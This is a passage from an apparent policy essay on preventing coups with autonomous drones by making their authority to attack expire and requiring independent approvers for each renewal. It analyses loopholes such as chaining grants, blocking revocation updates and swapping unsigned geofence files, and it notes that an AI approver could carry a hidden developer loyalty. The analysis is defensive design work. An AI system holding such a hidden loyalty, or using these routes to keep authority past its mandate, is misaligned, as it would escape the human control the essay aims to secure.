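The navy could also keep the 24-hour ceiling and send three boats in turn, with grants that start 24 hours apart. Every grant would comply, and the patrol would have an armed boat for all three days. But the commander would have issued three days of authority at once, and that authority would continue even if the commander were arrested on the first evening. A loyal commander who works around the ceiling this way uses the same method as a plotter who reissues grants to fresh boats.

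A maximum duration stops a commander from extending a grant past the limit, but it does not stop chaining or reissuing. Shortening the maximum only makes chaining more work. With a four-hour maximum, the dismissed commander in the valley would have to issue 1,200 grants a day to keep the original 200 drones armed around the clock. That is a lot of work if someone has to load each grant by hand, but little if a computer can send them all.

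## Making each renewal a new decision and counting the total

A commander can chain grants together because they can issue each new one alone. An armed service could require an approver outside the command to sign every renewal, but that approver can sign a month of renewals in one afternoon.

Suppose the commander in the river valley tells the approver that radio coverage is poor and asks for 29 signed renewals, one for each of the following days. The approver agrees in good faith, so a single decision produces 29 genuine signatures. The government dismisses the commander at noon on day one, but the commander keeps loading one file each morning, so the drones stay armed until 06:00 on day 31.

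*Capabilities for Distributed Authorization in Information-Centric Networking* (2023), a paper on permissions that devices can store and pass on, describes the general risk that a permission issued while trust holds will be used after the trust has gone. The paper's remedy is to put start and end times in each permission. That isn't enough here, because each of the 29 renewals has valid dates. The drones need a fresh authorization that nobody can prepare in advance.

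### How a fresh authorization works

The approver has to sign something that doesn't exist until the renewal is due. A random number from the drone will do:

1. At 05:50, ten minutes before its grant expires, the drone generates a long random number, called a challenge. It stores the challenge and sends it to the approver with its own serial number and the current value of its renewal counter.
2. The approver decides whether to renew. If the answer is yes, the approver signs a message that contains the challenge, the serial number, a start time, an expiry time and the next counter value.
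3. The drone checks the signature, and checks that the challenge and serial number match its own. It also checks that the present time falls between the start and expiry times, that the period is within the ceiling, and that the counter value is higher than any it has accepted before.
4. If everything matches, the drone raises its counter, deletes the challenge and starts the new grant. If not, the old grant still ends at 06:00.

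The challenge stops anyone from signing renewals in advance, because nobody has on day one the number that the drone will generate on day 20. That number must be unpredictable. *RFC 8954*, an internet standard for checking whether a web certificate is still good, warns that an attacker who can predict the number can fetch replies early and replay them later. A commander could also make the drone generate 29 challenges on day one and send them all for signature, so the drone should keep only one challenge open at a time and discard it after a few minutes.

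Signed start and expiry times can partly replace a challenge from the drone, but they depend on a clock the commander can't change and on the signer dating the renewal honestly. CA/Browser Forum (2019), the industry group that sets rules for web certificates, noted that companies issuing certificates had repeatedly backdated them to avoid date-based rules. An approver can write any date on a renewal but can't answer a challenge before the drone has issued it. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, on how devices prove their condition to a remote checker, using a challenge requires an extra round trip and keeping a record of the challenge, but the two sides don't need synchronized clocks.

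The counter protects against someone who restores an old copy of the drone's memory. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes this attack on a proposed system in which AI chips stop working unless they hold an unused licence from a regulator. The chip's owner saves a copy of the memory, uses a licence, and then restores the copy so that the chip has no record of using the licence. On a drone, the restored copy would bring back an old challenge, and the old signed reply would match it. Petrie's defence is a counter made of tiny fuses, which the chip can blow but can't repair.

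Petrie expects a chip to have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. A drone that has 100 and uses one per renewal can renew daily for 100 days, and then needs a new part. This would inconvenience a loyal government in a long war, but it would also give each drone a crude lifetime limit that nobody could raise with a signature.

A fresh signature proves that the approver could have refused, but not that anyone thought about the decision. An office with thousands of renewals a day will be tempted to have a server sign them automatically, and Petrie suggests immediate signing of this kind for chips that a regulator has already cleared. Automatic signing is still much better than 29 stored renewals. If the government dismisses the commander at noon, someone can switch the server off, and all 200 drones will stop attacking by 06:00 the next day without receiving any message. But the server will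 keep signing if nobody outside the command has noticed a plot.

### What the count should attach to

Once an operation reaches a cumulative time cap, routine renewal ends and someone has to decide whether it should continue. But if the cap applies to each drone separately, the commander can get around it by bringing in more drones, just as a soldier can fetch another mine dispenser.

Suppose the cap is six days per drone and the commander wants 100 drones armed at all times. By rotating the 200 drones in the valley and the 100 in the depot in three shifts of 100, the commander can keep 100 armed for 18 days. Each additional 100 drones adds six days. Counting something other than days per drone would leave other loopholes.

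| What the count attaches to | Who can keep the count | How a commander gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone | The drone itself | Brings in drones with unused time |
| The commander | An office that records all of the commander's grants | Has a loyal deputy issue the next grants |
| The area | An office that records all grants in the area | Moves the operation to the next valley |
| The operation | The office that opened the operation | Declares a new operation |

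The operation is probably the best choice, provided someone other than the commander opens it. The office can then give it a budget in drone-hours, so that reissuing grants to fresh drones shortens the operation instead of prolonging it. With 200 drones armed around the clock, the unit uses 4,800 drone-hours a day, and a budget of 24,000 lasts five days. If the commander adds the 100 depot drones, the budget lasts three days and eight hours.

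A budget in drone-hours still allows a small force to operate for a long time. With 24,000 drone-hours, 20 drones could operate for 50 days, and 20 may be enough to hold a presidential palace. The operation therefore also needs a final date, after which none of its drones accepts a renewal. A final date is the easiest cap to enforce because nobody has to count anything, and each drone just compares the stored date with its clock.

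The budget is harder to enforce because it is shared. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user and can pass parts of the work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that asks two other agents to buy one each. Neither exceeds its own limit, but the user ends up with two items. The paper's solution is to reserve part of the total before each purchase, checking and reserving in a single step so that two agents can't both take the last item.

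For drones, the office would deduct 24 drone-hours before signing each one-day renewal. If it never learned whether the drone received the renewal, it should count those hours as used. Zhou and Zhang recommend the same caution for a purchase whose outcome is unknown.

The office can also divide the budget beforehand. In *Concordat* (2026), a software tool for AI agents, an agent that hands over work gives up part of its own allowance, so the two agents can't both use the same part. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount to another agent. The developers fixed the error, but the software that counts drone-hours could easily contain a similar one, and a commander's staff would have strong reason to look for it.

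The loyal-deputy loophole has a similar remedy. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, also charges each agent's spending to the agent that created it. It sends every request for review to the human at the top, so no agent can approve a request from an agent below it. Under equivalent rules, a deputy's grants would count against the commander's total, and the commander couldn't approve the deputy's renewals.

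### Expiry and renewal in computer security

Computer networks have used expiring permissions for decades, on a far larger scale than any army has. Their designers were mostly worried about thieves, which affects how much of their approach a drone designer can borrow.

Kerberos lets people log in once to an organisation's network and then use its services. A central server gives each user a ticket, a digital pass that expires. The specification, *RFC 4120* (Neuman, 2005), recommends a maximum of one day for a ticket and one week for all its renewals together. The organisation that runs the server sets both maximums. Each renewal has to go through the server, but no person has to approve it. The server may check a list of stolen tickets, and Microsoft notes that the user's computer must also present a fresh proof of identity. The server then issues a ticket with a new session key and a later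 expiry time, and leaves the rest unchanged. Renewing a drone's authorisation should likewise change only its times, so that nobody can widen the geofence under cover of a routine extension.

The one-week limit stops a thief who has stolen a ticket without the password, though the rightful user can log in again and start another week. A dismissed commander is like a former employee who still knows the password, so the government has to close the account as well as limit each series of renewals.

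Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, issues temporary credentials that let a program act in a certain role, such as managing a database. According to AWS's *API AssumeRole*, the customer's administrator can set a role's maximum session at anything from one to 12 hours. If a program uses one role's credentials to take on another role, which AWS calls role chaining, the new credentials last at most one hour. Even an administrator with full control of the customer's account can't raise this limit, because AWS controls it. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* lists an exception for applications running on servers rented from AWS.

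The user can't raise the one-hour limit on each session, but there is no limit on the total time. A program with temporary credentials can request the next set from AWS without human involvement. AWS checks whether the role's permissions still allow the request, so an administrator can end the series by changing them. Until then, a program with suitable permissions could keep renewing its access an hour at a time.

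Web certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine, also have a maximum life that the holder can't change. The CA/Browser Forum's members are companies that issue certificates and companies that make browsers or other software that relies on them. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lowers the maximum in steps from 398 days to 47. According to DigiCert, one of the issuers, the limit is 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029. Twenty-five issuers voted for the ballot, five abstained and none opposed it, and all four browser makers that voted were in favour. A ballot needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers', so no single issuer could raise the maximum again.

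A site's owner can't renew a certificate alone, because an issuer has to sign the new one after checking that the owner controls the site's address. Renewals are unlimited, and the issuer may rely on an earlier check instead of making another. The ballot reduces the permitted age of that check from 398 days to 10, and the limit was 200 days in July 2026 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). Under the old rules, the check behind a certificate could be 796 days old when the certificate expired, and from 2029 the maximum will be 57 days.

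The delays add up in the same way for drones. If an approver signs 24-hour renewals but confirms only once a week that the commander still holds office, a drone could keep attacking for up to eight days after a dismissal. A designer who wants a one-day limit has to make the approver check the commander's status at every renewal.

The forum also said it prefers short certificate lifetimes to cancelling bad certificates because cancellation needs several parties to act in time, and they often don't. Expiry needs no further action from any of them, and the forum called its enforcement "incredibly reliable". This is good evidence for expiry times in general, but weaker evidence that they would constrain plotters, because the owner of an ordinary website gains little from defeating the limit.

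### Authority that can only shrink

Recent designs for AI agents also limit what a holder can pass on. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes permissions that a holder can narrow, without contacting the issuer, before handing them to another agent. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built a system of this kind. An agent can pass on fewer powers, a smaller budget or an earlier expiry time, but never more than it received. The software rejected all 100 of Prakash's attempts to exceed these limits. However, the budget in each permission caps only that permission, and Prakash leaves the total to whatever software runs the agents.

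*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running total. Each agent inherits the amount that earlier agents in the chain have used, and the ceilings can be lowered but not raised. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do never grows as authority passes down the chain. The proof covers one session and assumes that the attacker can't work across sessions or tamper with the system that keeps the count. It therefore doesn't cover a commander who can open new operations at will, because each operation is in effect a new session.

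In all these designs, the person at the top of the chain can start another chain. The rule would bind a commander only if the commander's own authority were a narrowed part of someone else's. For example, a defence ministry could sign a 14-day authority for the valley with a budget of drone-hours. The commander could then issue any grant within those limits, even while the link to the ministry is down, and the drones would reject anything larger. But a commander dismissed on day one could keep issuing grants until the budget or the 14 days ran out. The ministry's authority caps the total but doesn't make each renewal a new decision.

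### When a drone is out of contact

A fresh authorization needs a message in each direction, and a jammed drone can neither send its challenge nor receive the reply. The designer can either make the drone stop attacking when its grant expires or let it carry preloaded grants for later periods. A preloaded grant can't contain the answer to a future challenge, so the drone has to accept it without that answer, which lets the commander chain grants again.

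Kerberos has a version of a preloaded grant for jobs that run overnight or later. The server issues a postdated ticket, which can't be used until its start time has passed and the server has validated it. If someone has reported the ticket stolen in the meantime, the server refuses to validate it. The computer has to reach the server when the job starts, which a jammed drone can't do, though the scheme would otherwise suit drones well.

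Another idea is to cancel stored grants in bulk. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) labels each authorization with the number of the current period of authority. When the authority changes, the number goes up, and the system rejects any stored authorization with the old number. A government could raise the number when it dismisses a commander. But a drone that hasn't received the new number will go on accepting the old grants, and the RFC Editor warns that an attacker can hold a device in a past period by blocking such updates. A commander who controls the base's radios and loading cables could block them this way. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a system for judging permissions offline, has the same limitation, since a device can apply a cancellation only if it already has a copy of it.

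If drones accept preloaded grants only while the link is down, a plotting commander can make them accept the grants by switching off the transmitter. A designer should therefore assume that a plotter will use every preloaded grant, even in perfect radio conditions. If each drone in the valley carried two extra 24-hour grants, the drones would serve the dismissed commander for 66 hours instead of 18.

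**Preloading a small, dated total** suits weapons that must work alone for days. Petrie's chips can hold several licences to avoid interruptions, but Petrie notes that owners could stockpile them for a time when the regulator stops issuing more. Each licence permits a certain amount of computing, so it remains valid until the owner uses it. A grant with an expiry date is safer because it lapses even if unused, so a plotter can't save it for a coup. Petrie would also have the regulator ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. An office that signs drone grants could do the same to keep the stock from growing.

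*A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture* (2019) proposes a similar trade-off for people who must prove their identity offline. They collect signatures in advance from a key that nobody can revoke but that expires after a limited time.

For the armed boat on a 72-hour patrol, the office could preload three one-day grants. Together these give the commander as much time as a single 72-hour grant, and a designer should count them as 72 hours. Their advantage is that each day can have its own geofence. On day three the boat could attack only in the sector where it should be by then, so a commander who turned it towards the capital could not use its weapons there. The office has to set the number of grants itself, because a commander plotting to misuse the boat would ask for a month's worth and claim that enemy jamming made them necessary.

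**Returning to a point of contact** keeps every renewal fresh. A drone that lands every eight hours to refuel can send its challenge from the ground and may get a reply within minutes. A courier could also carry challenges and replies for a drone base in place of a radio link. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests something similar for AI chips, with a regulator delivering licences on physical media. If the courier needs five hours each way, the drone must keep its challenge open for at least ten hours, and the approval is five hours old when it arrives.

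The farther a boat patrols from the point of contact where it renews its grant, the less time it has on station. If the grant lasts 24 hours and the patrol area is six hours from the nearest point of contact, the round trip takes 12 hours and leaves 12 armed hours on station. An enemy that finds the point of contact can also attack it or wait there for the boats.

**Falling back to a lesser mode** avoids the choice between full authority and none. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes AI chips that shut down or run at reduced capacity when their licence expires, until the operator gets a new one. Similarly, a drone whose authorization has expired could keep watching and recording but not attack. The army would still have a lookout, and the drone could resume attacks once it regained contact and received a new authorization. A plotter could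 also use the drone to find opponents for soldiers to arrest, but the drone couldn't kill anyone itself.

A self-defence mode is riskier. If a drone whose grant has expired may still fire at anyone who attacks it, the dismissed commander can use it to attack the police by sending it to hover over a police station. When the police shoot at it, it shoots back. The designer could limit self-defence to evasion and shooting down incoming missiles, and should require the drone to leave the area or land when its grant expires. If it can still fire at people, the self-defence mode needs its own expiry time.

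A navy could combine these methods by giving each boat three days of preloaded grants, then limiting it to surveillance until it returns to a point of contact. Small drones that land several times a day have little need for preloaded grants, and letting them carry some for convenience would mostly benefit a plotter.

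## Giving the power to renew to someone else

Requiring a fresh authorization restrains a commander only if the person who signs it can refuse. Suppose the approver for the river valley is a major on the commander's own staff who can't refuse. The major answers every drone's challenge at 05:50 with a genuine signature, and the 200 drones stay armed for as long as the commander likes.

The second approver therefore has to be outside the commander's control, and giving the job to another office does not guarantee that.

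### What makes an approver independent

A commander who can transfer or dismiss approvers can keep replacing them until one signs. The person who requests renewals should therefore have no say in appointing, promoting or removing the person who grants them, and the approver should serve a fixed term. If drones accept a new approver's key on the day of the appointment, a plotter can dismiss the approver at noon and have a successor sign the next morning's renewals. A 14-day wait before drones accept a new key would let every current grant expire first. That wait could also leave loyal units without an approver, so the office needs several keyholders whose terms overlap.

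The approver also has to know whether the commander has been dismissed. If the government dismisses the commander at noon but the approver hears only from the commander's headquarters, the approver has no reason to refuse renewal the next morning. Whoever can dismiss a commander should tell the approver directly, over a channel the commander doesn't run. If that channel stops working, the approver should find out why before approving any renewal. Forethought similarly recommends that trusted outsiders receive information about who is using military AI systems and for what.

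The renewal key, like the key that can raise the ceiling, must be inaccessible to the commander. Otherwise a plotter with a technician's help can renew the limits without the approver's consent.

Approvers who fear for their careers or their safety may sign against their judgment. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later forced him out. Judges have much stronger job security, but they face pressure too. In the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Annual Report 2025*, the office's director listed "threats of impeachment and physical harm against judges" among the judiciary's urgent concerns. A law against reprisals won't stop soldiers from threatening an approver in person, so it also helps if the approver works far from the commander's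 troops.

The approver also needs the right to stay silent. An approver who doubts the commander can let the grants end at 06:00 by not signing, which is much easier than making a public accusation or ordering a recall. A badly written rule can take this right away, for example by treating an hour without an answer as consent or by letting the commander sign when the approver is absent. The rules should also forbid anyone from ordering the approver to sign, because a military approver who stayed silent after such an order would be disobeying it.

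### Who could do the job

An approver who is independent of a colonel may not be independent of the defence minister, so the table compares six candidates by which plotters they could plausibly stop. The speeds are rough guesses and assume that somebody is on duty.

| Candidate | Could stop | Probably couldn't stop | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher headquarters | A field commander | Anyone above it in the same chain of command | Minutes |
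| Parallel command, such as another armed service | A field commander or the head of one service | A minister or head of state who commands both | Minutes |
| Civilian official in the defence ministry | A general | The minister or head of state | Minutes |
| Judge | A general, minister or head of state | A leader who already controls the courts | Hours |
| Legislative panel | A general, minister or head of state | A leader whose party controls the panel | Hours to days |
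| AI system that checks legality | A plotter who can neither alter nor deceive it | Whoever controls its instructions and updates | Seconds |

A higher headquarters is the easiest choice because it already follows the battle and approves other risky steps, such as laying scatterable mines. A parallel command offers more protection because its officers don't depend on the commander for promotion. The Red Army tried a version of this with political commissars, Communist Party representatives who had to countersign commanders' orders at various times until 1942. But the commissars answered to the party leadership, so they protected it from the generals without limiting its own power.

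Judges and legislators have a better chance of stopping a head of state. US federal judges hold office for life, and judges in many countries already decide urgent requests at night. But on such requests they usually hear only the side that wants permission. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on US government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, can appoint outside lawyers to advise it. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, that court and its appeal court made seven such appointments in 2024. A judge deciding whether to renew drone grants could likewise have an adviser whose job is to look for reasons to refuse.

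A legislative panel is too slow for daily renewals, but it would suit the decision of whether to continue an operation that has reached its cumulative cap. A duty officer in another service or a civilian office could handle the daily renewals.

An AI system could answer renewal requests at any hour and would have no career to protect. But anyone who can change its instructions can control how it responds, and a commander can feed it false reports. It would have to judge legality in the middle of a constitutional crisis, as would the law-abiding robot that Forethought would like to see. A developer could also build in a hidden loyalty. For this reason, Forethought wants several independent AI projects to develop military systems, and an AI approver should come from a different developer than the drones' software. It could be an additional check that can block a renewal but can't grant one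 alone. Even then, whoever controlled it could disarm every unit that depended on it by blocking renewals.

Any of these approvers will find it easier to refuse a renewal if they decide only whether the commander still holds office and whether the operation is still one the government has authorized. A judge can answer those questions without knowing anything about drone tactics. The approver then has no reason to second-guess the commander's plan, and a commander whom the government has dismissed can't get a renewal by citing the threat from enemy tanks.

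### Several approvers instead of one

Forethought's two ways of dividing control over military AI could both apply to renewals. In one, orders pass through several officials. Lower-ranking officers each command a small group of weapons, and a senior officer can use a large force only by going through them. If ten captains each controlled renewals for 20 of the 200 drones in the valley, and four refused to help a dismissed commander, 80 drones would stop attacking. This restores some of the protection that armies get from soldiers who can refuse to take part. But the captains still work for the commander, who can replace them.

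If orders instead need several approvals, possibly with a judicial veto, a large group of weapons can still act together. Forethought suggests that larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers. For example, a grant for another day in the same valley could need two signatures, and a grant for a new operation near the capital could need four.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a plotter to keep drones armed, but it can also make it easier to disarm everyone else. Suppose the plotter captures the office that renews grants for the whole army, instead of commanding the drones in the valley. The plotter then signs renewals for one friendly unit and none for the others. Within 24 hours the loyal units' drones stop attacking, and the friendly unit faces much less resistance. This is a serious danger because a few battalions can be enough for a coup.

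If a renewal needs *k* signatures from *n* approvers, a plotter must win over *k* of them to keep drones armed, or *n* − *k* + 1 to stop renewals. Raising *k* therefore makes the first attack harder and the second easier.

| Signatures needed | Approvers a plotter needs to keep drones armed | Approvers a plotter needs to let grants lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
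| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

If renewal requires signatures from both of two approvers, either one can disarm the army by refusing to sign. Requiring two out of three prevents this and lets renewals continue if one approver is ill or out of contact. But this rule gives little protection if one minister can dismiss all three approvers, because a plotter then needs only that minister's help. A plotter who wants grants to lapse could also arrest two of the three approvers or cut their communications, so they should work in different places and use different networks.

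Other measures can limit the damage from a captured office. The army can assign different units to different offices, so that capturing one disarms only some of the drones. It can also keep enough crewed weapons, which don't need grants, to defend the government without drones. The office can report automatically to the legislature whenever renewals for many units stop at once. An emergency override would be riskier. If one official can renew grants without the approvers, a plotter will try to become that official or win them over.

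### Whether approvers refuse

An approver who can refuse may still approve every request. No army has published a record of approvers renewing or refusing drones' authority to attack, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of permission.

Nuclear weapons have the strictest rules. The United States requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to one. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in a control centre must turn switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in a second centre must send the same command. Many American nuclear weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links. The troops who hold a weapon don't have its code until higher command sends it with the order to use the weapon.

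These launch rules show that armed forces can make a commander depend on someone else's consent even when minutes count. They provide little evidence about whether that person would refuse, because launch crews train to carry out an order once they have confirmed it is authentic. The president needs nobody's consent to order a launch, so the rules restrain only everyone else. The launch code also stops restraining the troops once they have it, much as renewals signed in advance by an approver would stop restraining a commander.

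The best-known refusal took place on a Soviet submarine during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a staff officer of equal rank, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagreed about how close the captain came to firing. If the story is right, it may have mattered that Arkhipov didn't owe his position to the captain, but one disputed case can't show how often approvers refuse.

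A US wiretap order lasts at most 30 days, and the police need a judge's approval for each extension, so it closely parallels a short grant with a second approver. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, judges authorized 1,242 extensions that year, averaging 30 days each. Judges extended one federal order in a California drugs case ten times, so a 30-day wiretap lasted 330 days with a judge's consent at every step. Most wiretaps were far shorter, with an average of 47 days in operation.

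The report counts extensions as "requested and authorized" and gives no separate figure for requests that judges refused. The record is clearer for first applications. Judges authorized all but eight of 30,694 applications from 2005 to 2015, according to the summed yearly figures in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*.

In 2015 alone, judges received 4,148 wiretap applications and refused none. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) treats this as evidence of "overwhelming deference to law enforcement". That may be right, but prosecutors know what judges require and may drop weak cases before a judge sees them. Approval rates can't distinguish a judge who signs everything from one who receives only good applications.

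The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows how much depends on what officials count. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified the proposed orders in only eight. But the government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's own statistics, which start from the drafts and also cover physical searches, look very different:

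| Outcome in 2025 | Proposed applications |
|---|---|
| Granted | 157 |
| Modified | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 |
| Denied in full | 3 |
| Total | 257 |

By this count, the court modified or denied 39% of what the government first proposed. The denials include drafts that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them. The modifications include only substantive changes, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts lists shortening the requested duration as one. In 2024 the court denied 15 of 352 applications in part and none in full.

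These figures are the best evidence here that approvers push back, although they usually do so by changing requests rather than refusing them. The figures also come from judges, who have a week to read a draft and staff to question it, whereas a duty officer with ten minutes before a grant expires has no such time or help. A renewal office should be able to shorten a requested grant, and it should record every request, including those the commander withdrew after the office expressed doubts. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether an office with a 100% approval rate ever resisted a request.

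Even an excellent approver will rarely refuse a renewal. The 200 drones in the valley each need one daily, which makes 73,000 a year, and if their commander stays loyal and the operation remains authorized, it may be right to approve every one. How well the approver limits lock-in depends on how likely they are to refuse the morning after the commander is dismissed, and years of routine approvals provide almost no evidence of whether they would.

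El Salvador is an example of a friendly body holding the power to renew. On 27 March 2022, after a wave of killings left more than 80 people dead, its legislature declared a state of exception. This suspended constitutional guarantees on legal defence, the time limit on administrative detention and the privacy of correspondence. The measure lasts about a month at a time, and the legislature must vote for each extension. According to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026), it approved the 57th on 24 November 2026, extending the emergency to 27 December, four years and nine months after it began.

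President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, dominates the legislature (La Prensa, *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos*, 2026). In the 60-seat chamber, 57 members voted for the 55th extension (News Millenium, *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción*, 2026) and 57 for the 56th (Diario Co Latino, *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción*, 2026).

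Supporters can argue that the legislature keeps renewing the emergency because it works. News Millenium credits it with 1,212 days without homicides since it began, in a country that had 106.3 murders per 100,000 people in 2015. Critics can point to the more than 93,000 arrests, reported by La Prensa, that were made while suspects lacked their normal protections. The votes don't settle that dispute, but they do show that requiring a monthly vote by a separate institution puts no practical limit on duration when its members are allies of the person asking. An independent legislature might have ended the emergency, or renewed it because the public wanted it to continue.

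### Command, delay and dismissal

Many officers would object that a second approver violates unity of command, the principle that one commander should direct all the forces working towards an objective. An outsider who can disarm 200 drones during a battle can affect its outcome without being responsible for the troops who depend on the drones. The Red Army, which had made its commanders share authority with commissars, restored sole command in October 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad.

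A second approver for renewals would have much less power than a commissar. The approver can't choose targets, move drones or give the commander orders, and the commander has full control until the grant expires. Commanders already accept similar limits on mines and nuclear weapons. But the objection still has some merit, because an approver who wrongly refuses a renewal could get soldiers killed. Limiting the approver to questions of office and authorization makes such mistakes less likely than letting them judge the operation as a whole.

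Delay is a more practical problem. Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approver who had to confirm every target would either slow the weapons down or approve targets without looking. A renewal, by contrast, comes up once a day at a time known in advance. The unit can ask at 04:00 for a grant that starts at 06:00, which leaves two hours for questions or a second attempt. The drawback is that the approval is two hours old when it takes effect, so a dismissal at 05:00 would come too late to stop that renewal.

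Units in heavy fighting could also have one emergency hour per operation, which the commander can use without asking anyone. A plotter would certainly use it, so in the valley the drones would serve the dismissed commander for 19 hours instead of 18. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for protecting troops whose approver doesn't answer in time.

The strongest objection is that a powerful leader can replace the approvers or abolish their office. El Salvador's constitutional court might have restrained the government during the emergency, but in May 2021, ten months before the emergency began, the new legislative majority dismissed and replaced all five of the court's judges.

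Besides its point about opportunists, Forethought gives other reasons to build safeguards even if a leader might remove them. A leader can't always remove a safeguard alone, and the people who share authority under it have a reason to defend their share. And before anyone knows who will be able to seize power, even powerful leaders have an interest in rules that stop their rivals from seizing it.

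These arguments are more convincing for some approvers than for others. A legislature or a rival armed service has allies and a public voice, and it would lose real power if a leader took its veto away. An obscure office in the defence ministry has few defenders. In one of Forethought's own scenarios, the judiciary, under pressure from a popular president, allows government staff to be replaced with loyal AI systems. In the Salvadoran case, the institution that should have defended the court dismissed its judges. So an approver can slow a leader with that much support and make the attempt more visible, but probably can't stop the leader.

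### The Autonomous Warfare Command

These choices will matter for the Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), the planned four-star headquarters for American drone efforts, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. He promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The two leaders of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, report directly to Hegseth.

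The published plans are mostly about buying drones quickly and training people to use them. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarizes an open letter from the team's leaders, who want to give frontline troops more control over procurement decisions and money. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up a component command. Vincent quotes a memorandum of 30 November whose mission statement is to "build and sustain" unmanned capabilities and "deliver persistent combat power". The last phrase could mean supplying drones to other commanders or operating them directly.

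As Vincent describes them, neither the September announcement nor the November memorandum assigns the power to set, load or renew engagement limits, so it is unclear whether the new command would hold all three powers.

A separate organisation with a similar name already has an operational role. U.S. Southern Command, which is responsible for Central and South America and the Caribbean, launched the SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command in 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub Unified Command*, the SOUTHCOM organisation's purpose is to employ autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, including against cartel networks. Its role does not show what powers the larger command has.

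Congress could still decide who holds the renewal key for AutoWarCom. The November memorandum directs the team to confer with Congress by 31 December 2026 on the authorities the new command should have, and to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress creates the command by law, it could require an office outside the command to hold the key and bar the command's head from appointing or dismissing the people who use it. If the defense secretary instead creates the command by delegating existing powers, the secretary could set up the same separation, but a later secretary could cancel it without asking Congress.

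## Protecting the settings between approval and launch

An approver who holds the renewal key may still not control what the drones do. In the challenge-and-reply exchange, the approver for the river valley signs only the times of each grant. If the geofence is sent in a separate, unsigned file, someone on the base can change its radius from 10 km to 30 km after the approver has agreed to it. The drones then have a genuine 24-hour renewal but a boundary that nobody outside the command has seen.

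### Who handles the file

In the valley, a settings file might pass through six steps between the planner's desk and the armed drone.

| Step | Who handles the file | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The commander's planning staff | The file differs from what they tell the approver |
| Approval | The approver | The approver reads a summary instead of the file |
| Transfer | Signals staff or a courier | Someone edits or swaps the file |
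| Loading | Ground crew with a loading device | The crew loads a different file or an old one |
| Start-up | The drone's computer, which technicians maintain | Altered software ignores the limits |
| Arming | Weapons crew | The crew arms a drone that failed its checks |

Everyone in the table except the approver would normally work for the commander, so a designer can't rely on any of them to report a change the commander ordered.

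The settings also need as much protection as the drone's program, since a changed radius can do as much harm as changed code. The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) follows this principle by defining software to include configuration files, data files and outside parameters that affect how a weapon operates.

### How a drone can check what it receives

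A digital signature over the whole file protects it in transit. The approver's computer calculates the signature from every value in the file, so if anyone changes a 10 to a 30, the drone's check fails. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on protecting robots from hijacked missions, explains that a valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the message and nobody modified it afterwards, but does not prove that the mission is safe or correctly written.

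The US Air Force requires encryption, signatures or similar protection when critical nuclear software travels outside the weapon system's immediate control. If developers put the software on a write-once disc, they must compare the copy with the original bit by bit, using a different program from the one that wrote the disc. This prevents a single faulty or corrupted program from both introducing an error and hiding it.

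Under two-party signing, the drone accepts a file only if both the commander and the approver have signed it, so neither can change the values alone. The approver has to read those values on equipment that the commander's staff don't maintain, because otherwise the screen might show 10 km when the file contains 30 km.

Both signatures on an old file remain valid. Suppose the approver agreed to a 30 km geofence during last month's offensive and to 10 km this morning. The ground crew could still load last month's file, by mistake or on purpose. Each file therefore needs a version number. The drone stores the number of the last file it accepted in one-way memory, as it does the renewal counter, and rejects any file with a lower number.

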